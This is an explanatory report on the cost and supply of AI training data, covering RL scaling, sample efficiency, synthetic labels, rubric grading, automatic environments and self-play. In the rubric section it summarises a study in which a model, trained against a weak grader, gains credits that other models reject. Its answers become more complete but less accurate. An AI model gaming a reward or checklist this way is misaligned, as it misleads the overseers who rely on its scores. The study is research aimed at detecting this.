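Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate rests on little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a handful of points. Small differences in those readings change the result considerably. If 100-fold more training adds 33 points, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000-fold more, not 10,000-fold. Epoch AI also cites a study in which an improved training method had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used, although at a much smaller scale. It thinks better and more varied tasks have probably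 steepened the curve since o1, in which case Ord's estimate partly reflects how poor the early tasks were.

Epoch AI's other reply is that models are getting cheaper to run. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For instance, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in those eight months. This weakens Ord's worry that longer reasoning will remain expensive for users, but it doesn't make the next improvement in training cheaper.

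The two arguments also support each other less than they seem to. If reinforcement learning always yielded a millionth as much information as pretraining, its curve would shift but its slope wouldn't change. The slope falls only if the information per unit of computing keeps shrinking during training, as happens when attempts get longer. *DeepSeek-R1* gives some evidence of this, since the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 rounds. If the average length grows in step with the number of attempts, 100 times the computing produces only 10 times as many grades, which alone would halve the slope.

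### How much more data models need than people

In June 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) published *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the difference is only 50,000-fold for one trained on 10 trillion.

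The essay also uses learning to drive as an example. A teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training data, Patel says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

One objection is that evolution did our pretraining for us. Patel answers that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a model that occupies terabytes. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each take up only about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens Patel's argument.) The genome's size shows that we aren't born with the equivalent of a trained model. Evolution may instead have found good settings for learning, with the learning itself happening within a lifetime. But a small genome could still encode assumptions that save an enormous amount of data, so evolution may explain much of the gap without having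 stored any facts.

Another objection is that people learn from sights and sounds as well as words. Patel accepts that counting these would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which could reduce the gap to about a thousandfold. But people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else, so Patel doubts that sensory data is what makes us clever. This argument seems right about sight or hearing separately, but it is a weaker reason to ignore experience in general, since a blind child still touches things, moves around and finds out what happens.

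A language model also learns a wider range of things than the person it is compared with. A large model picks up some law, medicine and chemistry, dozens of human languages and most programming languages, which is more than anyone could learn from a lifetime of reading. The total number of training tokens therefore overstates how much data the model needs for any one skill.

The cost of expert data depends more on how much of it a model needs to learn one more skill after pretraining. Patel claims that a pretrained model needs 100 professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. Patel supports this with job listings from data suppliers, not a measurement. Current models can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, with no additional training, which is evidence against this claim.

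DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives partial support to each view. A student who spent ten minutes on each of its 5.3 million attempts would need about 440 years of full-time work, and students get good at competition maths with far less practice than that. But the attempts used computing power, not expert labour. Supplying a model with data becomes expensive if it needs thousands of different tasks for each skill and experts have to write them all, but not necessarily if it needs thousands of attempts at each task.

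Even then, the inefficiency can be worth paying for. Patel points out that a human who learned this inefficiently would never be worth training, whereas a model can use what it has learned across billions of sessions. Ten thousand eight-hour tasks would cost $44 million. If the resulting skill is useful in a billion sessions, that is 4.4 cents per session. If it is useful in only 10,000, the data costs $4,400 per session, and hiring a person is probably cheaper. Data costs should therefore matter much less for common office work than for rare specialities.

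### Could larger models make up the difference?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps they could become as efficient as people simply by growing. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, suggests otherwise. It estimates a model's average penalty for predicting the next token as

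$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data.

Computing is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A developer with a fixed budget gets the lowest penalty by adjusting the two until moving a little more computing from one to the other no longer helps. At that point,

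$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

so the parameter penalty is β/α times the data penalty. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The parameter penalty disappears, and the developer can cut the data until the data penalty has grown enough to fill the gap. If *D′* is the smaller amount of data,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

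With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this ratio is about 8.5, so an infinitely large model would still need more than a tenth of the data to do equally well. Growing from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5. The exact exponents make little difference. If β were also 0.34, the ratio would be 7.7.

The limit depends on the starting point. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this optimum, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A model with a fifth of the parameters and five times the text takes the same amount of computing to train, but its parameter penalty is more than twice its data penalty. Starting from that model, unlimited parameters could cut the data needed about 66-fold. That is much more than Patel's figure of about ten, but far less than the thousandfold gap that remains after counting sensory data.

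A more serious weakness is that the law measures next-word prediction, which people do much worse than models. Two learners with the same penalty may differ greatly in how quickly they pick up accounting. The calculation is good evidence that size alone won't let developers pretrain on a human-sized library, but it provides very little information about how many expert tasks a larger model would need afterwards.

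### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

If computing is expensive and a model learns little from most attempts, spending more on the tasks themselves may be worthwhile. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) made this argument for Mechanize in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. A developer can buy a few carefully built tasks or generate many cheap ones, which are less varied and give weaker signals. Erdil and colleagues predicted that by about August 2026 AI companies would favour quality and pay a few thousand dollars per task.

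Their estimate begins with the length of an attempt. They put the average at around 100,000 tokens for the most advanced tasks of the time and, because lengths were growing fivefold a year, expected 500,000 a year later. They valued tokens at $15 per million, the price xAI charged outside customers for output from its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 attempts per task. One training run would then use

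$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

of computing on each task. Developers use a task in several research and production runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

Data and computing are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a developer has $1 million and training on each task uses $2,400 of computing. The developer can train a model on 400 tasks that cost $100 each, or on 333 tasks that cost $600 each. Although the price per task is six times as high in the second case, the developer gets only a sixth fewer tasks. The $600 tasks are the better purchase if the model learns more than about 20% more from each.

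Poorly chosen tasks waste even more money. At a 3% pass rate, the developer spends about $560 on average for each group of 64 attempts that contains a success. At 0.1%, it spends about $7,700. A free task that the model almost never solves can therefore cost far more in total than a well-calibrated task bought for $2,000.

Erdil and colleagues go further and predict that spending per task on data and computing will rise in proportion. That follows only under certain assumptions. Suppose the amount a model learns from a task grows as *d*^γ, where *d* is the price of the task and γ is between 0 and 1. If *c* is the computing used per task, a fixed budget achieves the most when

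$$d = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,c$$

The best price rises in proportion to the computing cost, but the two are equal only if γ is 0.5, which means that doubling the price makes a task 41% more useful. If doubling the price makes it only 15% more useful, γ is 0.2 and the best price is $600. The argument implies that very cheap tasks are probably a mistake, but the best price remains unknown because nobody has published a measurement of γ.

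The $2,400 is also uncertain, because it multiplies several rough guesses.

| Assumptions | Computing per run | Over five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues' forecast | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt, as in August 2025 | $96 | $480 |
| 16 attempts per task | $120 | $600 |
| Computing at a third of the customer price | $160 | $800 |
| 16 attempts and a third of the customer price | $40 | $200 |
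| A million tokens per attempt | $960 | $4,800 |

Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1's training, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 attempts for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For hard tasks, 64 is still plausible, since some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128.

The assumed price of computing is harder to defend. Erdil and colleagues treat the price customers pay as the developer's true cost, because a company can't sell the output of chips it is using for training. This is right only if customers would buy all the extra output at full price. Otherwise, the developer's cost is closer to what it pays for the chips and electricity.

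*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a September 2025 post by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a lower estimate. It assumes that one run on a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 of computing. Greenblatt agreed that it could be reasonable to spend a similar order of magnitude on the environment. But in the comments, Greenblatt wrote that Mechanize had probably overestimated what average spending would be a year later by a factor of ten or more. Greenblatt's reasons were that customer prices could easily be three times the cost of computing and that many training tasks are much shorter than the hardest ones.

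Greenblatt expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing for reinforcement learning, because they already know how to buy computing on a huge scale but can't increase their output of good environments as quickly. One piece of work can also produce many similar environments, which lowers the cost of each.

Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the answer, since its business is building environments and its essay ends with an advertisement for engineers to build more. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but the uncertain choices behind it should be checked, except for the number of reuses, which the essay calls conservative. Barber and Denain took their $2,400 figure from Mechanize, so their survey adds no independent support.

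The surveyed prices are a better test. In January 2026, five months after the forecast, most tasks sold for $200 to $2,000. This was below the "few thousand dollars" that Erdil and colleagues expected, but mostly above what tasks would sell for if the forecast were ten times too high. The forecast period still had about seven months left. The prices also exclude the buyer's own spending on checks, so the full cost of a task may have been closer to the forecast than the market price suggests.

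## Can models produce and check their own training data?

Models can already produce and check much of their own training data, often for a small fraction of what people charge. The savings are most secure where something outside the model, such as a software test or a proof checker, can check the result. Where the only check is another model, the data tends to stop helping sooner, and its errors are harder to notice because different models often make the same ones.

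Developers replace people with models at four points in producing training data. A model can pick the better of two outputs, so nobody has to read both. It can grade attempts against a rubric, so experts only have to write the rubric. Software built around a model can produce whole tasks and environments. In what researchers call self-play, a model can also set itself problems and learn from trying to solve them.

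### Comparing outputs

Comparisons of human and synthetic data usually use the same number of examples of each, which ignores the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead compared them at equal budgets. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts.

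To make the synthetic data, a small model took on a random persona, wrote a conversation or a post, and produced two responses to it. A larger model then judged each pair 32 times, in random order, and the majority decided. This cost $0.0102 per comparison for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. Nearly all of the money went on judging, which cost about $1,050 for the helpfulness data, compared with about $16 for writing it. Since 92% of the votes agreed with the majority, fewer votes per pair would probably have been almost as good and much cheaper.

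The assumed price of a human comparison was $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. This is close to the $1.25–$1.67 that a five-minute comparison would cost in wages.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

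The measure of success was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending on helpfulness and the first $100 on summarisation. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. When the budget reached $1,000, Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the pairs came from one small generator and one judge, so the later pairs probably added little new information.

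Spending up to $1,000 on human data barely improved helpfulness. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data remained behind synthetic data for all three models. Llama reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic. Qwen's win rate on summarisation fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons and recovered only after thousands more.

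Combining human and synthetic comparisons didn't help either. Synthetic comparisons are so much cheaper that a developer who spends 90% of a budget on people still gets 14 of them for every human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried spending 95% to 99% of $13,000 on people, but the average result almost never beat the better of the two sources used alone. They didn't test having people judge only the cases that are hard for models, which is a more promising way to divide the work.

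Data from humans was not always high quality. One popular dataset uses Reddit votes as a proxy for preferences, but jokes and early comments also attract votes. Training on it made all three models worse.

These results come from small models, a small generator and only two training runs per setting. The human price is an estimate, though any price from $1.00 to $1.60 gives the same pattern. A more serious concern is that the model that judged the results may favor the style that another model had rewarded. On 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 66–78% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 60–80% of the time. A huge bias is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

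The comparisons also required no special expertise. A specialist's comparison costs $28, more than 2,700 times as much as a synthetic helpfulness comparison, but the small models in this experiment probably couldn't have replaced the specialist.

### Are cheap labels as good?

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., April 2026) measured the quality of model-made labels more directly, using the task of detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The researchers bought 3,800 training labels from crowdworkers for $316 and got labels for the same comments from GPT-5.2 for $4.10. They then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on other comments that several people had labelled.

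The classifiers' scores run from 0 to 1 and account for both false alarms and missed cases. With 3,800 training labels from either source, GPT-5.2's labels gave a clearly higher score than human labels for one classifier (0.760 against 0.726) and scores within 0.004 for the other three. GPT-5.2 produced 24,774 labels for about $28. Compared with training on the 3,800 human labels, training on this larger set raised the scores of three classifiers by 0.024 to 0.045 and lowered the fourth's by 0.022. So the model's labels were about as good as the crowdworkers', and their low price made it possible to use far more of them.

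The quality of the labels depended on how the researchers asked for them. They split the decision into two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays them negatively. GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition when asked a single overall question, but 34% when asked the two questions. In a pilot, crowdworkers had also agreed poorly when asked a single question. Somebody still had to find the right instructions, but that cost doesn't grow with the number of labels.

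Classifiers trained on model-generated labels were more confident in their errors than classifiers trained on human labels. With human labels, the classifiers made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. That share was 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from a Qwen model. A moderation system that sends only uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss more mistakes if its classifier were trained on model-generated labels.

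Some mistakes were common to every model. Hakimi and colleagues tried four combinations of model and instructions, and all four flagged a share of comments about border control that was 45 to 63 percentage points higher than the share people flagged. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores. Checking the labels with a second model wouldn't have exposed the error, and the researchers noticed it only because people had labelled the same comments.

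### Grading against a rubric

Choosing the better of two outputs requires a view of overall quality. A rubric breaks that judgment into smaller ones. For each task, somebody writes criteria and gives each a weight. A grader model then decides whether an attempt meets each one. In the simplest version, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the rubric for the furniture maker's strategy memo gives 3 points for estimating the cost of each shop, 2 for comparing Poland with another country and 1 for naming the main competitors. A memo that does the first and third gets 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Partial credit means that fewer groups of attempts end in a tie, so fewer are wasted.

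Grading with rubrics costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. The grader model cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Each step covered 32 prompts with eight attempts each, so grading each attempt cost about a tenth of a cent. If experts had needed half an hour per prompt at $105 an hour, the criteria would have cost about $21,000, and almost all of the money spent on writing and applying the rubrics would have gone to the experts.

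Writing a single rubric for a whole type of task can reduce that cost. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric made at the investment company Vanguard for a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria that a grader model could apply to any query. At five minutes per query and $105 an hour, the experts' time would cost less than $900.

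The new reward combined the rubric with an automatic measure of the search results. It gave different scores to attempts at the same query in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. Search results improved by up to 6–7%. But the questions came from a public dataset, and the automatic measure used its known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works where no answers exist.

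Another way is to have a model write the rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these rubrics are largely limited to the model's existing knowledge. If that knowledge didn't include Poland's ban on most Sunday trading, for example, the rubric would have no item on whether the memo had allowed for it. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) adds a separate step that tests whether each rubric leads to the same choice recorded in a labelled comparison. The paper calls this a weak safeguard, and it works only where such comparisons already exist.

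Rubrics improve models. The method in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) beat other forms of reinforcement learning across 14 benchmarks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The project got better results with both than with either alone.

The choice of grader strongly affects how much of the improvement is real. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weaker grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a better one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then checked the criteria that the grader newly credited the trained model with meeting. By the end of training with the weaker grader, all three rejected 65%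 of these credits in medicine and 75% in science. With the better grader, all three rejected 15–28%, and the share didn't grow during training.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer never made, or accepted something only related to the topic. Shared mistakes like these limit how much a panel of graders can help. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its grader on the median score of several models, which removes a mistake that one model makes alone but not one that most of them make, as happened with the comments on border control.

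Even the better grader couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, because the rubrics mostly gave credit for what an answer included. Mahmoud and colleagues work for a company that sells expert-made data, so the conclusion that rubrics need more care suits their employer. Still, one would expect judges to disagree in this way if a model learns to satisfy a checklist. Fixing the problem requires better criteria, and writing them takes some of the expert work that rubrics were meant to save.

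### Building tasks automatically

For software, models can create tasks as well as grade them. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) contrasts an early collection of about 2,400 bug-fixing tasks, which researchers configured by hand, with a later one of 50,000, in which language models planted the bugs.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public account of models producing and checking training data. The project started from about 572,000 code changes on GitHub. For each change, a team of AI agents worked out how to install the software, wrote a setup script and wrote tests. The system then ran the tests, which had to fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. Another agent looked for shortcuts, such as a script that always reports success.

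About 8% of the changes, 45,320 in all, became working environments, at a cost of $891,000, or about $20 each. Many were still too easy or impossible, so the researchers had a strong model attempt each task four times and kept those it solved once or twice. This filtering cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments, bringing the total cost to $163 for each one kept.

This is only slightly below the $200–$2,000 that suppliers usually charge for a task. The saving is smaller than for labels because computers had to run all the discarded candidates too. The process also depended on free human work, since programmers had already found and fixed the bugs.

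Filtering by difficulty catches some faults that running the tests can't. For example, it catches tests that require a function name the task never mentions, because the strong model keeps failing them. The filter is much worse at finding tests that accept bad work.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the strong model's successful attempts at these tasks solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2% after training on an older automatic collection. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the scores were 66.0% and 63.4%. Fu and colleagues also report gains of 8 to 12 points on MATH-500, though some of that may come from learning to follow instructions, which the original models had not been trained to do. Larger developers use similar methods. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes automatically built environments that helped train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3%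 on SWE-bench Verified.

Tasks cost much less when many of them share an environment. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines simulated tools and databases, and got 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments. Building the environments took about 4,000 tokens per candidate, or 6 cents at $15 per million tokens. This doesn't include writing out the tasks and rejecting the bad ones. The researchers sampled 100 of the remaining tasks, and the reference solution worked in every case.

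*Envs-FORGE* (2026) admits a generated task only if its reference solution passes its tests. This check is necessary but fairly weak, because one model writes the instruction, the solution and the tests together. If the model misunderstands the subject, the solution and the tests may share the same error and so agree. Running the code exposes many such errors when the task is to fix a bug in a program, but if the task is to prepare a tax return, the solution and the tests could both apply the wrong rate.

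### Games, proofs and self-play

Corrections are easiest to produce in games. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can score a finished game almost instantly and without error. AlphaZero, a 2017 system from DeepMind, was given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and reached superhuman play by playing against itself. Its opponent improved as it did, so nobody had to supply opponents of the right strength.

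A formal proof checker does the same job for mathematics. In a language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step does. How convincing the argument sounds makes no difference, and a wrong proof can get through only if the checker has a fault. Experts therefore don't have to inspect the checker's decisions, and each check takes only some computing, however long or difficult the proof is.

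However, the checker doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. A model could generate true statements like 17 × 24 = 408 forever and learn nothing. The checker also doesn't assess whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If a translation from ordinary language leaves out a condition, the result may be trivial or false. People therefore still have to choose good problems and state them correctly, but they don't have to grade the attempts.

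Software lies in between, because tests are easy to run but cover only part of what matters. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model play two roles. In the first, it explores a real code repository, plants a bug and removes the tests that would reveal it. The system checks that the bug breaks something. In the second role, the model sees the removed tests and tries to repair the code. Failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

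If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the model earns this reward for planting the bug:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug that is fixed in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.775, while a bug that is fixed in half of them gets 0.1. The formula should push the model to plant bugs that are hard but possible to fix. But the results were almost the same as when every valid bug got the same reward, probably because a single noisy number gives the model little information about how to plant a better bug.

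The instructions mattered more. When the researchers only asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It learned more when they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It also beat ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same repositories along with human-written bug descriptions and tests. This is the strongest evidence in this section that a model can improve without human-made tasks, but the model still needed human-made code. Wei and colleagues note that someone who learned only by experimenting with the Python language could master Python, but would never discover what large software projects contain.

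A later replication, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), was much less encouraging. It used a version of the method on a different model, starting from 101 tasks. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by only 1.4 points, from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores vary between repeated tests. In a sample of 63 generated tasks, the model failed all four attempts at 47 and passed all four at 3, so 79% of the tasks gave it nothing to learn from.

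The researchers then added a stronger model as a teacher, which solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. After the weaker model imitated successful repairs like these, it sometimes succeeded on tasks it had always failed, and reinforcement learning could then improve it further. This raised the total gain to 4 points. The method works well for catching up with a stronger model, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger teacher. It would have to get those first successes from people, from many more attempts or from easier versions of the tasks.

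The difference between the two studies may come from the starting models. Wei and colleagues used one that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so it may have been easier to improve. Liang and colleagues also worked with far fewer source tasks.

### When model-made data makes models worse

Training repeatedly on model output can gradually destroy knowledge, starting with rare facts and unusual styles. This problem is known as model collapse. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on those texts, it cannot learn about the disease, and neither can any later model in the chain.

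Developers can greatly reduce the risks of training on synthetic data by keeping the real data alongside it, so that rare material stays in the mix, and by discarding output that fails an outside check. The check adds information that didn't come from the model, so training on verified output can improve a model when training on unfiltered output may not.

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much synthetic data different parts of training can tolerate. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on tool-use tasks such as programming and web browsing. The table gives the range for the methods they tested.

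| What software generates | Cost of each | Worth, if a real one is 1 | Synthetic items per real one at which results fall 5% below real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | $3.80–$4.10 | 0.66–0.71 | 8.1–9.4 |
| Task | $0.15–$0.21 | 0.51–0.57 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Attempt | $0.02 | 0.31–0.42 | 1.2–1.7 |

The worth figures assume equal amounts of real and synthetic data. He and colleagues attribute the order to how much outside checking each item gets. An environment is a program, so its code has to run at every step. A task only needs a result that a grader can check, and it can still be unrealistic, too easy or too hard. A model's own attempts mostly reflect its existing behavior.

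The experiments also suggest that variety helps more than volume. In mathematics and coding, doubling the number of environments removed about 25% of the avoidable loss (a measure based on failure to complete tasks), while doubling the number of tasks removed 16% and doubling the number of attempts removed 7%. In other fields, the largest gains came from new repositories, apps or websites, while new material inside a familiar repository added very little.

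That is a problem for automatic generation, because the cheapest thing it produces is new tasks in a familiar setting. Calculations by He and colleagues suggest that a new repository, app or website is the best purchase if it costs less than about $40. Fu and colleagues spent about $70 per repository just on building environments, and a simple copy of a website sells for about $20,000. But the $40 limit comes from small models and small budgets. A developer that spends thousands of dollars on computing for each task could justify paying far more for a new setting.

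## Has a shortage of data slowed AI progress so far?

There is little sign that a shortage of data has slowed AI progress as a whole. Free text has lasted longer than forecasters expected, and the length of software tasks that models can complete has grown faster since 2024 than before. Much of this progress came from spending far more on computing and expert work. Progress has also been uneven, with the most striking results in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved with unlimited expert data, so a shortage may have slowed progress without being detected.

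### The stock of free text

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. They counted about 10 trillion tokens of it, roughly half from websites and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, explain why they pushed back the date when they expect training text to run out. Carefully filtered web text proved at least as good for training as curated text, which raised their estimate of the supply fivefold. Models could also learn from several passes over the same text, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Together these changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens. Their new central estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expect, with 80%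 confidence, that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032.

Text can be reused after a model trains on it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of which came from collections that Nvidia had already released to the public. A developer runs out of text only if it wants a training set larger than all the usable text combined.

DeepSeek's latest training set is still well below that limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion tokens, just over a tenth of the 300 trillion. But the 300 trillion counts repeated passes over the same text. If repetition inflates the total two to five times, there are 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, and DeepSeek's set equals a fifth to a half of that. If training compute grows fourfold a year and developers split the growth evenly between larger models and more text, the amount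 of text doubles each year, and DeepSeek would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2029.

Other developers may have used more of the available text. Dwarkesh Patel's essay on sample efficiency puts the largest training sets in the hundreds of trillions of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they used five times the amount of text per parameter that is most efficient for training, and by 2025 if they used 100 times that amount. Some companies may therefore have already run out and filled the gap with repeated, private or synthetic text. If so, running out did not stop their models from improving.

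Elon Musk told a livestream audience that AI training had used up nearly all human knowledge the previous year, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. The published training sets don't support a claim that broad.

A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text again. Up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, according to research summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), but the benefit of further passes falls quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited computing. After too many passes, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of its training text and got worse at predicting other text. Making the model ten times larger helped only slightly.

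Making models larger keeps helping for longer when there is far more text to start from. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that growing models while keeping the text at 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more computing before progress levelled off. If text ran out, models could therefore keep improving for some time, at greater expense, before further improvement became impossible.

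Some kinds of text are already scarce. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government has a plan for 2028 to build national datasets for AI. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematical text and medical data as scarce too. These shortages make progress uneven, although a model that has learned chemistry from English text can often use that knowledge in Chinese.

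Researchers who work on data shortages tend to describe them as a more general problem. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that computing is no longer the main bottleneck, but the best-known pause in pretraining suggests otherwise. After GPT-4.5, developers stopped increasing the scale of pretraining for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a lack of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to turn computing into performance. The pause did slow one part of training, but if text had been the main limit, companies would probably have had chips to spare.

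### Data, algorithms and computing as sources of progress

A shortage of good data would do more harm if good data had been the main source of past progress. In September 2026, Patel and J. Han published an experiment designed to separate the effect of better text from that of better training methods.

Researchers chose one public model recipe (the model's design and training method) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was for GPT-2 and the newest was for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, came from a general crawl of the web, filtered by a program its developers had trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

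Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They measured each improvement by how much less computing a model needed to reach the same score, so a 12-fold gain means it needed a twelfth of the operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

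If the two gains were independent, changing both would give a 44-fold gain. Patel and Han found that the effects on test scores were mostly additive, but the yearly gain they report from changing both, 1.57-fold, compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The savings in computing therefore overlap considerably, and neither figure cleanly measures what one change adds to the other.

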